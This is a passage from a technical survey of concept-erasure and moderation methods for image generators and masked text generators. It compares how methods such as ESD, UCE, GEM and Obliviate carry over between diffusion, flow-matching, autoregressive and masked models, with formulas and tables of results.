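They did not test autoregressive or masked generators, whose unfinished pictures look different. Halfway through generation, a model that writes image tokens row by row has produced a sharp upper half and no lower half. A next-scale model has a complete but coarse picture, which is closer to the auditor's usual input. A masked model has finished patches scattered among gaps. Repair would also differ. In a masked model, the operator could mask the bad region's tokens again and have the model refill them. In a row-by-row model,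 the operator would have to regenerate everything from the first bad token onward.

The same problem affects ordinary chat services. A service that streams replies from an autoregressive model can run a moderation classifier on the text so far and stop when it turns harmful. This works because the text so far is a normal beginning of a reply, and the model will not go back and change it. A masked diffusion language model can fill in words out of order, so after a few rounds it may have produced only some words near the end and a heading in the middle. A classifier trained on complete openings has not been trained on such fragments, and the words that make the reply harmful may be filled in last.

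The simplest remedy is to run the ordinary text filter, unchanged, on the finished reply. The service then can't stop generation early, although a model that generates text block by block allows some early stopping because the filter can check each finished block. The other remedy, which resembles GuardPaint's, is to check unfinished drafts. A masked model predicts every hidden position in every round, so the service could fill the gaps with the current predictions and check the result. Early drafts will be poor and may change completely in the next round, so the developer would have to retrain the classifier on drafts and set a separate alarm threshold for each stage of generation.

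## Does concept erasure carry over from diffusion to flow-matching models?

Concept erasure changes the generator itself, so it can fail in a new generator where a filter would still run. Erasure methods rely on the prediction target and the network, both of which changed between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. According to *EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), these changes limit how well the older erasure methods transfer. Two early methods help separate the causes, because one depends on what the network predicts and the other on how the prompt enters it.

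### ESD and UCE

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. It fine-tunes the generator against a frozen copy of itself. For an unwanted concept c, such as nudity, the frozen copy makes two predictions from the same noisy sample, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅. The difference between them is the concept's effect. ESD subtracts a multiple η of that effect from the empty-prompt prediction, and trains the model to output the result whenever it receives c:

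target noise = ε̃(∅) − η · (ε̃(c) − ε̃(∅))

The tilde marks the frozen copy. The formula is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, so after training the prompt "nudity" should steer the model away from nudity. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *GEM* that ESD is slow because the sampler has to run partway before each training step to produce a noisy sample. ESD also tends to damage concepts related to the erased one.

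Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2024, needs no training. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt reaches the picture through cross-attention layers, in which each image position looks up information in the prompt. Each layer has two matrices, called key and value, that convert the prompt's vectors into the form the image positions use. UCE replaces such a matrix W₀ with a new matrix W. The new matrix should treat the unwanted concept's vector c like the vector a of a harmless substitute, and treat the vectors k of other concepts as before. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, give the objective as

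minimize Σ ‖Wc − W₀a‖² + Σ ‖Wk − W₀k‖²

where the first sum runs over the concepts to erase and the second over those to keep. This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ W₀acᵀ + Σ W₀kkᵀ) · (Σ ccᵀ + Σ kkᵀ)⁻¹

A computer can solve the erasure formula in seconds. The formula has no noise or velocity term, so it is the same for diffusion and flow-matching models. But it requires a matrix that acts directly on the prompt's vectors.

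### Rewriting ESD for velocity

Substituting the earlier conversion from velocity to noise, ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t) · v̂, into ESD's target gives

target noise = xₜ + (1 − t) · [ṽ(∅) − η · (ṽ(c) − ṽ(∅))]

The sample xₜ appears exactly once because the weights on the two predictions, 1 + η and −η, add up to one. The noise prediction of the model in training is xₜ + (1 − t) · v̂(c). When the loss subtracts the target from it, xₜ cancels:

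ESD loss = (1 − t)² · ‖v̂(c) − [ṽ(∅) − η · (ṽ(c) − ṽ(∅))]‖²

The velocity version of ESD is the original formula with velocity in place of noise, apart from a factor of (1 − t)². *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the velocity formula without that factor, as do Grebe and colleagues.

Leaving the factor out is probably an improvement, because it would shrink the loss to a hundredth at t = 0.9, early in generation, and the early steps seem to matter most for erasure. With Differential Vector Erasure, a sampling-time method described below, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues kept most of the effect when they intervened only in the first 8 of 28 steps, where t runs from 1 to 0.75. A literal conversion of ESD would give errors in those steps at most a sixteenth of the weight of errors near the finished image.

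The derivation also settles most of a disagreement over whether ESD can be applied to flow-matching models. The method needs only a change of objective, and other researchers have made that change and run the modified version. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues left ESD out of their tests on FLUX because it operates on predicted noise, which they say makes it incompatible with a model that predicts a vector field. Their objection holds only for the unmodified code.

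### What the new network breaks

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use joint attention instead of separate cross-attention layers. Text and image tokens form one sequence, and every token can attend to every other. Fan and colleagues name this difference as the first obstacle to applying ESD, UCE and a related method, MACE, to the newer models.

Joint attention is a much smaller problem for ESD than for UCE. ESD uses gradient descent, so a developer can choose other layers to train. Grebe and colleagues trained the matrices that produce attention queries and keys in some of FLUX's transformer blocks. With UCE, the developer has to know in advance which vectors will enter the edited matrix. After one block of joint attention, the text tokens contain information from the picture and from each other, so there is no longer a fixed vector for "nudity". Only the network's input layers receive the text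 encoder's output unchanged.

Grebe and colleagues applied UCE to FLUX's entrance layers, as UCE's developers suggest. FLUX passes the outputs of its two text encoders, T5 and CLIP, through separate linear layers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 combines the two outputs before the corresponding layers, and the researchers could not get UCE to work there. Both models use rectified flow and joint attention, so the failure comes from how the text encoders are connected.

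They also left out Receler and STEREO, two methods for early Stable Diffusion models that search for remaining traces of a concept and erase those too. They say these methods "or their existing implementations" did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5, so it is unclear whether the methods themselves fail or only the published code does.

T5 also makes erasure harder. Some erasure methods compare text vectors to decide which concepts are related to the target. When Fan and colleagues searched T5's vocabulary for the words closest to "nude", the top three were "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5's output is also about 18 times as large as that of the CLIP encoder in older models, so searching for adversarial prompts during training takes a lot of compute. A diffusion model that used T5 as its encoder would have the same problems.

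Some older methods intervene during sampling without changing the weights. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues applied several of them to FLUX.1-dev and counted exposed body parts in images from 4,703 risky prompts. The original model produced 605. GLoCE, designed around the U-Net's internal activations, reduced the count to 512, and SAFREE, which relies on CLIP's text vectors, reduced it to 440.

They blame flow matching itself for the problems with a third method, Safe Latent Diffusion, which compares the predictions for the user's prompt and the unsafe concept and makes a correction where the two are close. Near the finished image, they argue, velocity predictions for different prompts are all close, so the method fails to identify which parts need correcting. But the conversion above implies that noise predictions on the same path differ by only (1 − t) times as much, so they would be no easier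 to tell apart. The problem may come from the method's threshold rather than the use of velocity. After a search for better settings, Safe Latent Diffusion left 218 exposed body parts, but the images were blurred.

### Methods built for flow matching

EraseAnything, which its developers call the first concept-erasure method made specifically for flow-based image generators, is still based on ESD. It trains a LoRA, a small set of added weights, at two levels, the lower to remove the concept and the upper to protect everything else.

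The lower level combines the velocity version of ESD with a penalty on attention to the concept's word. Fan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original method, explain that the penalty is possible because joint attention still assigns a weight to each word of the prompt. Setting the weights for "soccer" to zero removes soccer from the picture, but a misspelling such as "soccerrs" brings it back, so they train the model to ignore the concept instead of deleting the word's weights at run time. They also shuffle the words of the training prompts so that the model can't just learn to ignore one position.

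The upper level keeps the model's velocity predictions the same for unrelated concepts and trains the model to treat the target word more like unrelated words and less like its synonyms. A language model picks the unrelated words because T5's word similarities are unreliable. EraseAnything++ replaces the two levels with one constrained optimization problem, in which each training step reduces the erasure loss as far as possible without raising the preservation loss by more than a set amount.

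GEM gives the model a specific alternative to imitate. For nudity the alternative, or anchor, is the prompt "fully dressed". A frozen copy of the model predicts one velocity for the anchor a and another for the unwanted concept c. Training then uses two distances:

d₁ = ‖v̂(c) − ṽ(a)‖, the distance to the safe prediction
d₂ = ‖v̂(c) − ṽ(c)‖, the distance to the unsafe prediction
loss = max(0, d₁ − η · d₂)

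With η = 0, the model has to match the safe prediction exactly. With η = 1, the loss reaches zero as soon as the new prediction is closer to the safe one than to the unsafe one, even if it is far from both. This may explain why, in one series of runs by Grebe and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 1 cut the share of images with nudity from 16.3% to 4.4% but also moved the generator's ordinary images much further from the original model's. GEM trains only on the early part of generation and handles several steps of one sampling run together. It erased nudity in under four minutes, compared with 32 for ESD.

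GEM grew out of an analysis of EraseFlow, which appears to work quite differently. EraseFlow considers the whole path from noise to image and raises the probability of safe paths when the prompt is unsafe. Grebe and colleagues simplified its objective in stages until only a velocity-matching loss remained, and trained FLUX with each version. On the nudity subset of the risky prompts, 9.8% of images were unsafe with the original objective and 8.5% with the final version. On a set of adversarial prompts, the figures were 42.5% and 44.9%. An objective defined by the probabilities of whole paths can thus amount to comparing predictions at each step, as ESD's does.

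Differential Vector Erasure leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the velocity during sampling. Let w = −v̂ be the velocity in the direction of generation, from noise towards the image. At each step the network predicts w for the user's prompt, the unwanted concept and a safe anchor. The method then computes

Δ = w(anchor) − w(unwanted)
s = w(user) · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The score s is strongly negative when the user's prompt pulls the picture towards the unwanted concept. If s is below a threshold τ, the sampler adds γ(τ − s) · Δ/‖Δ‖ to the velocity. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues set τ = −15 and γ = 3. A score of −25 triggers a correction of 30, which raises the score to +5, while a score of −10 triggers none.

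The threshold protects unrelated pictures. Without it, and with γ = 2, the number of exposed body parts fell from 605 to 22, but image quality collapsed. With the threshold and γ = 3, the number fell to 146 and quality hardly changed. The extra predictions triple the time per image, from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Correcting only the first eight steps reduces the time to 8.6 seconds but leaves 212 exposed parts. The same settings also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the number fell from 277 to 77.

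*FlowErase-RL* (2026) trains the model by reinforcement learning, using scores for finished images. The model generates a group of images for each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the target is nudity, the score combines a nudity detector's output with how well the image matches a version of the prompt without nudity. A second score, used on unrelated prompts, rewards images that fit the prompt and resemble reference images. Training devotes more time to the second score when erasure is going well and less when erasure gets worse.

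These scores can be reused with any image generator, though the training algorithm still has to be adapted to how the generator samples. *FlowErase-RL* also tests transfer in the opposite direction, from flow matching to diffusion. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method cut the number of exposed body parts from 743 to 29, but image quality dropped sharply, which did not happen on FLUX. The proposed explanation is that the older model is smaller and so easier to damage.

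### How well ported and native methods erase

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, who ran UCE and their own double projection on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. Double projection is a stricter relative of UCE. It first chooses a substitute a by projecting the unwanted vector c onto a set of safe concepts. It then takes p, the part of c at right angles to every concept it must keep, and changes the matrix by

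ΔW = W₀(a − c) · pᵀ / ‖p‖²

For a preserved concept k, pᵀk = 0, so the change has no effect. For the unwanted concept c, pᵀc = ‖p‖², so the new matrix maps c to exactly W₀a. UCE only balances these two goals.

They erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used an image classifier to check for them.

| Method | Model | Erased object still recognized | Loss of accuracy on other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
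| UCE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| UCE | FLUX | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| Double projection | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
| Double projection | FLUX | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

Before erasure, the classifier recognized 85.9% of the objects generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 90.6% of those generated by FLUX. Double projection transferred almost perfectly once its developers moved the edit from the attention layers to the embedding layers, and it did less damage on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion. The developers explain that in Stable Diffusion, information about each word's position mixes with the vectors the method tries to protect, and that editing the embedding layers avoids this. UCE weakened unevenly on FLUX, where it removed five of the ten objects completely but left golf balls in 76% of images.

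No paper here reports tests of ESD on both families, but results from two papers can be compared. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested a velocity version on FLUX, with nine objects in common. After erasure, a classifier still recognized these objects in an average of 7.7% of images from Stable Diffusion and 15.6% from FLUX. Nearly all of the difference comes from the French horn (1% on Stable Diffusion and 70% on FLUX). Without it, the averages are 8.5% and 8.8%. The FLUX test used only 20 images per object and the papers' scoring may differ, but these results give little sign that ESD is less effective when it works on velocity.

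Nudity is harder to erase, and more papers have tested it on FLUX. The next table combines three comparisons of ported and native methods. One native method, from *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), switches off selected neurons instead of fine-tuning. Each cell gives the remaining nudity, then the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ statistically. Lower is better for both.

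| Method | Designed for | Grebe and colleagues: unsafe images / FID | Zhang, Zhong and colleagues: exposed parts / FID | *FlowErase-RL*: exposed parts / FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 20.20% / 0 | 605 / 21.32 | 602 / 21.98 |
| ESD | diffusion | 17.62% / 4.12 | 506 / 23.08 | 419 / 21.60 |
| UCE | diffusion | 18.69% / 2.47 | 173 / 30.71 | – |
| Concept Ablation | diffusion | 12.43% / 8.12 | 344 / 22.66 | – |
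| MACE | diffusion | – | 256 / 24.15 | – |
| EraseAnything | flow matching | 17.73% / 3.81 | 199 / 21.75 | 360 / 23.23 |
| Minimalist | flow matching | – | 362 / 22.47 | – |
| Differential Vector Erasure | flow matching | – | 146 / 21.70 | 201 / 23.89 |
| GEM | flow matching | 6.77% / 8.20 | – | – |
| *FlowErase-RL* | flow matching | – | – | 53 / 21.27 |

The numbers are comparable only within a column. Grebe and colleagues used 931 prompts and measured FID against the original model's images, so the original model scores zero. The other two papers used all 4,703 prompts and measured FID against real photographs. *FlowErase-RL* also used a different model version, FLUX.1 schnell, rather than the FLUX.1-dev used in the other two columns.

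The best result in each column comes from the native method that the paper introduces. Among the other methods, native ones do not consistently do better. Concept Ablation, a diffusion method from 2023, left less nudity than EraseAnything in the test by Grebe and colleagues. It trains the model to respond to the unwanted prompt as it would to a safe anchor, and adapting it to flow matching takes the same simple change as ESD, replacing noise with velocity. On twelve kinds of object, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that Concept Ablation left 4.2% recognizable, compared with 3.3% for their own method, 26.3% for ESD and 28.8% for EraseAnything.

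In these tests, the methods with a specific safe anchor mostly did better than ESD and EraseAnything, which steer the model away from the concept without specifying a replacement. But when Grebe and colleagues erased gore, Concept Ablation left 66 of 100 images from simple prompts unsafe, while ESD left 4. Tuning may also matter, because they ran ESD with η = 1 and Fan and colleagues found that it works better on FLUX with stronger negative guidance.

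The two results for UCE show how much a method's performance can depend on how it is ported. In one column, UCE hardly reduces nudity or changes other images, while in the other it removes over 70% of exposed body parts but has the worst FID in the table. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took their UCE figures from the EraseAnything paper, whose port may have edited different layers or used a stronger edit. EraseAnything also performs much better in its developers' own results, where 199 of 605 exposed body parts remained, than in Grebe and colleagues' tests of the nudity checkpoint those developers released.

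Erasure methods ported from diffusion models often work well enough on narrow targets. Grebe and colleagues erased Albert Einstein, Angela Merkel and the cartoon characters Stitch and Son Goku from FLUX, one at a time. ESD, UCE and GEM each left the target recognizable in at most 2 of 100 images. Averaged over the four targets, other people or characters remained recognizable in 85% of images after UCE, 82% after GEM and 71% after ESD. Yet on simple prompts for nudity, UCE left 73 of 100 images unsafe, compared with 77 before erasure. UCE can redirect the few text vectors that correspond to a name, but many different words can lead to nudity.

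Erasing many concepts at once is harder for both ported and native methods. *FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by erasing twelve concepts together from FLUX.1 schnell. ESD left 482 exposed body parts in this test, up from 419 when it erased nudity alone. With *FlowErase-RL*, the count rose from 53 to 168 and FID tripled to 64.74. The paper's own method starts with twelve separately trained models, one per concept. A student model then generates images and, at each step, learns to match the velocity of the model trained for the concept in the prompt. On ordinary prompts, it learns from the original generator. The student left 66 exposed parts and kept an FID of 21.11.

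Attackers can also bring erased concepts back in flow-matching models, as they can in diffusion models.

Even a method designed for flow matching may not transfer between two models of that family. On FLUX.1-dev, Differential Vector Erasure removed objects while the classifier still recognized 86.3% of the other objects, close to the original 88.3%. In the *FlowErase-RL* tests on FLUX.1 schnell, it removed the targets just as well, but accuracy on other objects fell to 19.4% of its original level. Those tests kept each method's default settings, and schnell ran with 12 steps and weaker guidance instead of 28 steps and a guidance scale of 3.5. The method's threshold of −15 may be wrong for schnell. GEM was retuned for the move from FLUX to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Erasing Stitch there used an η of 0.2 instead of 2, a tenth of the learning rate and five times as much training. GEM then left Stitch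 in 2 of 100 images and preserved the other characters in 90%. EraseFlow was harder to tune on the same model. Stitch was still recognizable in about 77% of images after 14 rounds of training and in none after 15, but after 15 rounds the other characters survived in only 31%.

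## Does concept erasure carry over to autoregressive and masked image generators?

A developer can move ESD from diffusion to flow matching by replacing predicted noise with predicted velocity and changing little else. The formula also looks almost the same for a generator that works on tokens, with logits in place of noise. But ESD compares two predictions, and in a token model both depend heavily on the tokens the model has already chosen.

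### ESD on logits

Let h stand for the image tokens so far, called the prefix, and z̃(h, c) for the frozen copy's logits at the next position under the prompt c. ESD's target is then

target logits = z̃(h, ∅) − η · (z̃(h, c) − z̃(h, ∅))

In terms of probabilities, the target gives each token v a weight proportional to

p̃(v | h, ∅) · (p̃(v | h, ∅) / p̃(v | h, c))^η

If the prompt "nudity" makes a token four times as likely as the empty prompt does, the target cuts that token's weight to a quarter of its unprompted value when η = 1 and to a sixteenth when η = 2.

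When ESD is applied to a diffusion model, the frozen model makes both of its predictions from the same noisy sample. In a token model, the prefix takes the place of that sample, so both predictions should use the same prefix. A direct translation can easily get this wrong by generating one image with the unsafe prompt and another with the empty prompt, then comparing their logits position by position. By the two-hundredth token, the two prefixes show different pictures, and the difference in logits reflects the pictures more than the prompts. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mismatch in earlier work and reproduces it on Liquid, a language model that also generates image tokens. The images degraded badly well before the model stopped drawing the Coca-Cola logo.

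A shared prefix leaves another problem because an autoregressive generator never revises a token, and each token shapes the ones after it. If a row-by-row generator has already drawn a face and bare shoulders, a correction to the rows below has to fit a picture that implies a nude body. The result may be a patch of fabric with no garment around it. A correction to the first rows changes the context of every later token, often to one that training never covered. A diffusion model recomputes the whole picture at each step, so later steps can adjust the rest of the picture to fit a local change.

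In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied ESD to randomly chosen patches of images from Janus-Pro. Parts of the images collapsed. The erasure also generalized poorly. After they erased "nudity", the prompt "naked" still produced nudity.

The failure on "naked" probably comes more from how the model processes the prompt than from token order. Janus-Pro uses a language model for this, which Fan and colleagues expect to separate related words more finely than CLIP does. The wording of the erased concept does matter in such models. Shakibania and colleagues erased explicit content from Emu3-Gen, another next-token generator, using either a short prompt or a fuller description. Nudity remained in 27.8% of test images with the short prompt and 4.8% with the description. For Coca-Cola, the short prompt worked better. "Coca-Cola logo" left the brand in 4.1% of images, while a description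 of white script on a red background left it in 91.2%.

### Repairs for next-token models

EAR keeps ESD's goal but changes how training adds up the loss. The developer writes pairs of prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one with a substitute, and trains the model to respond to the unwanted concept's prompt as the frozen copy responds to the substitute's. EAR divides the image tokens into windows of consecutive positions and sums the loss over a whole window before updating the weights. It ignores windows whose loss is below a threshold, on the assumption that the concept does not appear there. The best window length varied from 24 tokens for Van Gogh's style to 100 for nudity, so the developer has to tune it for each concept.

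On Janus-Pro, EAR cut the share of images with a recognizable church from 100% to 11%, and the share in Van Gogh's style from 100% to 8%. On a set of 1,539 prompts, the share with nudity fell only from 57.7% to 24.8%, and FID rose from 25.4 to 50.4. Some of the safe images on that set are not evidence of erasure, because Janus-Pro generated nearly the same blue sky above a dark silhouette for many of the prompts, both before and after erasure. Apparently it could not interpret those prompts.

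Shakibania and colleagues, some of whom also developed GEM, repair the prefix directly. In their method, Obliviate, the frozen copy first generates a complete image from the unsafe prompt. It then reads that one sequence twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the empty prompt, which gives the target logits at every position. The model in training has to match all the resulting distributions:

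loss = (1/N) · Σ KL(target at position k ‖ model at position k), summed over all N positions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The shared prefix restores a condition that ESD always met in diffusion models, so Obliviate arguably adapts ESD more faithfully than the versions that failed.

Training on the whole sequence also helps. It began to remove the logo within 20 steps, while the logo was still there after 40 steps of updates at isolated tokens. The choice of loss mainly affects image quality. Replacing KL with cross-entropy on a single target token reduced nudity in Liquid's images by about as much, but FID worsened from 15.4 to 23.2. The paper's explanation is that many image tokens are near-synonyms, so training the model toward just one of them disturbs parts of the picture unrelated to the concept.

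The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the target before and after Obliviate.

| Target | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, human-checked prompts | 45.8 → 3.7 | 45.9 → 5.0 | 62.1 → 18.1 |
| Nudity, adversarial prompts (Ring-A-Bell) | 91.6 → 3.2 | 82.1 → 11.6 | 55.8 → 1.1 |
| Gore | 87.7 → 39.1 | 86.9 → 56.8 | 94.7 → 77.8 |
| Coca-Cola | 94.6 → 5.2 | 98.7 → 4.1 | 87.8 → 0.2 |

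The method works on all three models, but each needed a different strength setting. Shakibania and colleagues used η = 2 on Liquid, 1 on Emu3-Gen and 10 on Janus-Pro. On Emu3-Gen, raising η from 1 to 2 removed more nudity but worsened FID from 15.3 to 25.6. Gore was hard to erase on all three models. Erasing several concepts together also works less well so far. When they merged separately trained adapters for different kinds of object on Janus-Pro, one or two kinds disappeared completely, but with five, a classifier still found the objects in 47.6% of images.

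EAR did worse in their tests. On the human-checked nudity prompts, it left 28.3% of Janus-Pro's images unsafe and raised FID from 12.4 to 31.6, whereas FID was 12.3 after Obliviate. It hardly worked on Coca-Cola, leaving the brand in 85.6% of images. They trained the Coca-Cola version themselves with EAR's published code, and a poorly chosen window length might explain some of the weak result.

Negative prompting is a much simpler safeguard that needs no training. It replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with the unwanted concept. On Janus-Pro, it cut nudity on the human-checked prompts from 62.1% to 18.5%, almost the same as Obliviate, but it was much weaker against the adversarial prompts (19.0%, compared with 1.1% for Obliviate). It carries over to token models without a new objective because both of its predictions use the same image tokens generated so far.

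### Where a next-scale model fixes a concept

Next-scale models such as Infinity have a form of the same prefix problem, because an error in a coarse token map enters every finer map. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that applying diffusion erasure directly made these errors accumulate until the images collapsed. They instead gave the model in training and its frozen copy the same coarse maps, which the frozen copy had generated from a neutral prompt. The model then had to learn only how to respond to the unsafe words, without also adjusting to its own altered tokens.

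They also tried coarse maps from the unsafe prompt, and the images still partly collapsed. Obliviate uses unsafe prefixes successfully, but on next-token models and with a different loss. Training on neutral prefixes teaches the model to keep a safe image safe, while training on unsafe ones teaches it to correct an image that has started out unsafe. The edited model can encounter both situations, so a mix of the two prefix types seems worth testing.

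The full method, S-VARE, adds a loss designed for Infinity's tokens, which are made of bits. It treats the frozen copy's output for the neutral prompt as correct and trains on a token only if the model gets more than about 25% of that token's bits wrong. Infinity's own training flips up to 30% of the bits to teach the model to correct small errors, so S-VARE skips tokens with smaller errors. A second loss keeps the model's output for neutral prompts close to the original model's.

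On Infinity-2B, the smaller version, S-VARE reduced the exposed sensitive body parts found by the detector from 158 to 5 and kept 57 of the 112 ordinary ones, such as feet. ESD with the same neutral prefix left 21 to 26 sensitive parts but only 2 to 6 ordinary ones, so it removed nudity largely by badly degrading the people in the images.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SACE*, argue that training on every scale is a mistake. They measured how much the attention from image positions to the word "nude" increased at each scale. Nearly all of the increase came at the first scale, which has a single token, and they conclude that this token irrevocably fixes the concept. SACE therefore edits the model's response only at the first scale. It moves the logits for the unsafe prompt towards those for a neutral prompt, and penalizes the model if its distribution becomes too flat, since drawing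 from a flat distribution means choosing tokens nearly at random. A preservation loss protects the next three scales.

In the paper's tests on the larger Infinity-8B, SACE reduced the share of images in which human judges saw nudity from 97.7% to 17.5%, with no loss of image quality by FID. SACE was much less effective at removing churches, which a classifier still recognized in 65% of images (97% before), and at blocking adversarial prompts, which still succeeded 44.6% of the time (67.4% before).

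ScaleErasure, the method of Wang and colleagues, does the opposite. It skips the first two scales, because their few tokens mix the unsafe concept with the layout of the whole picture, and intervenes at scales 3 to 8. At each of these scales it makes extra predictions for an unsafe concept and a safe one. It picks out the tokens that attend more to the unsafe concept than to unrelated ones such as "sky". Within those tokens it picks the bits whose logits under the user's prompt are almost the same as under the unsafe concept. For these bits only, it replaces the usual guidance with

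guided logits = z(∅) + s · (z(safe) − z(unsafe))

This method is close to Differential Vector Erasure, the sampling-time method for flow matching, but uses logits instead of velocities. It needs no separate fix for prefixes, because the safe and unsafe predictions both start from the partly generated image. It also has much less overhead, adding only 9% to the time per image, because it intervenes at scales with small token maps.

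On Infinity-2B, ScaleErasure reduced the number of detected body parts from 1,042 to 182, while ports of ESD left between 296 and 466. ScaleErasure also changed ordinary images less than the ports did. The method has to select which tokens it guides. When Wang and colleagues guided every token at those scales, the share of unsafe images fell further, from 10.0% to 3.7%, but FID rose from 2.9 to 73.1.

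These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the first token permanently fixes the concept. If it did, ScaleErasure could not remove most of the nudity without changing that token, and SACE should have removed more churches. Yang and colleagues found that erasure became less effective when they added later scales, but they attribute this to a conflict with their preservation loss, which keeps those same scales close to the original model. Infinity's design suggests that the prompt has a strong influence from the beginning, but that later scales can still add or omit what it describes. The starting token is the average of the prompt's text vectors, and every later scale receives the full prompt again through cross-attention.

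The two routes may also explain why UCE does poorly on Infinity. Infinity's cross-attention gives UCE what it lacks in FLUX, a matrix that acts directly on the text encoder's output. Yet in tests by Zhong and colleagues, UCE left 122 of the 158 sensitive body parts. They attribute this to the robustness of the T5 encoder and the image transformer. Another possible reason is that editing the cross-attention matrices doesn't change the starting token, which still encodes the unsafe words.

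### ESD, MACE and EraseAnything on the same model

Results for the same erasure method vary widely between papers on next-scale models. Zhong and colleagues found that a version of ESD left churches recognizable in 3.8% of images. The figure was 93% for Yang and colleagues, who applied ESD only at the first scale and on the larger model. For S-VARE, it was 4.4% in its developers' tests and 88% in Yang and colleagues' reproduction. A port of MACE by Wang and colleagues ruined the images, with an FID of 120.3. Each of these figures describes one group's port on one model.

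*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* comes closest to a like-for-like test. It adapts ESD, MACE and EraseAnything to next-scale prediction, uses the neutral prefix from S-VARE for all three, and runs them on Infinity-8B with the same 4,703 risky prompts. It also introduces a method called LoCo.

LoCo first locates where a concept enters the image. For every layer, scale and position, it measures how much information flows from the concept's words by multiplying the attention they receive by the content they pass on. It averages this over many prompts and selects the top 5% of locations. The training-free version gives those locations a neutral prompt instead of the user's. The trained version uses only those locations to compute the training signal.

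A control experiment supports selecting the places with the highest scores. Replacing the prompt at the top-scoring 5% of places cut the image's similarity to the concept from 0.284 to 0.185 and left the background unchanged. Replacing it at the lowest-scoring 5% left the concept intact, and replacing it at a random 5% damaged the background more than the concept.

| Method | Designed for | Body parts detected | Violent images | FID after nudity erasure |
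|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 211 | 1,282 | 29.32 |
| ESD | diffusion | 144 | 845 | 32.14 |
| MACE | diffusion | 103 | 612 | 31.05 |
| EraseAnything | flow matching | 118 | 684 | 30.85 |
| EAR | next-token | 163 | 687 | 94.99 |
| S-VARE | next-scale | 82 | 384 | 30.14 |
| LoCo, trained | next-scale | 75 | 306 | 29.90 |
| LoCo, training-free | next-scale | 55 | 251 | 52.42 |

The ported methods removed between 32% and 51% of the detected body parts and left image quality nearly unchanged. On FLUX, in the tests described in the previous section, ESD removed 16% or 30%, EraseAnything 40% or 67%, and MACE 58%. This comparison suggests that the methods lost little effectiveness in the move to next-scale prediction once they had a stable prefix, but it is rough because detection settings differ so much. In images from the unedited Infinity-8B, this test detected 211 body parts, Yang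 and colleagues' test 811, and Wang and colleagues' 1,067, even though the last used far fewer prompts.

The ports were unfair in several respects, although the neutral prefix probably kept them from collapsing. One problem is that the formula for ESD subtracts probabilities rather than logits. If a bit has a probability of 0.3 under the neutral prompt and 0.8 under the unsafe one, then with η = 1 the target is 0.3 − (0.8 − 0.3) = −0.2, which no model can output. The same subtraction on logits gives a probability of about 0.04. Zhong and colleagues print the same formula and report that such subtraction often makes generation collapse. If the code in both papers follows the formulas, part of ESD's poor performance comes from the port.

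The port of EraseAnything omits even more of the original method. It has no penalty on attention to the concept's words, and it replaces ESD's negative guidance with training to match the neutral prediction. MACE's port trains on the same matching term after an initial edit to the attention matrices. The test therefore mostly compares variants of one objective rather than three complete methods. EAR, which the paper counts as native to next-scale models, was built for Janus-Pro, so its FID of 95 also comes from a port.

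LoCo's loss has the same two terms as the EraseAnything port, one for erasure and one for preservation, so the drop from 118 body parts to 75 mostly measures the effect of LoCo's selection of places. LoCo had a tuning advantage, since its 5% setting was chosen after several were tried on the same kind of prompts, while ESD ran with a fixed η of 1. On balance, the test probably understates what diffusion methods could do on a next-scale model.

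### Masked generators

The developers tested these methods on autoregressive models but not on masked image generators such as MaskGIT and Muse. How well they would work on masked generators can only be inferred, though the mechanism gives some guidance.

ESD should be easier to translate for a masked generator than for an autoregressive one. With x̃ for the partly hidden grid of tokens, the target at a hidden position i is

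target logits = z̃ᵢ(x̃, ∅) − η · (z̃ᵢ(x̃, c) − z̃ᵢ(x̃, ∅))

Both predictions start from the same grid, just as both start from the same noisy sample in diffusion. The developer can generate one image from the unsafe prompt, hide a random share of its tokens, and train on all the hidden positions at once. The developer can then repeat this with a different share of the same image's tokens.

If half the image tokens are visible and show a nude figure, the frozen copy will probably complete the figure even with an empty prompt. Its predictions with the concept prompt and the empty prompt are then almost equal, so training toward the target hardly changes the model. Training should therefore focus on grids with few visible tokens, much as GEM trains on the early part of generation in flow-matching models.

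Erasure could also damage a masked generator's images in a way that autoregressive models avoid. A masked generator samples each token it commits in a round independently of the others in that round. If erasure leaves two neighbouring positions each with an even chance of showing a coat or a dress, independent draws will disagree half the time and produce a garment that is part coat and part dress. An autoregressive model conditions the second token on the first, so it can match them. SACE's penalty on flat distributions might help, and so would committing fewer tokens per round.

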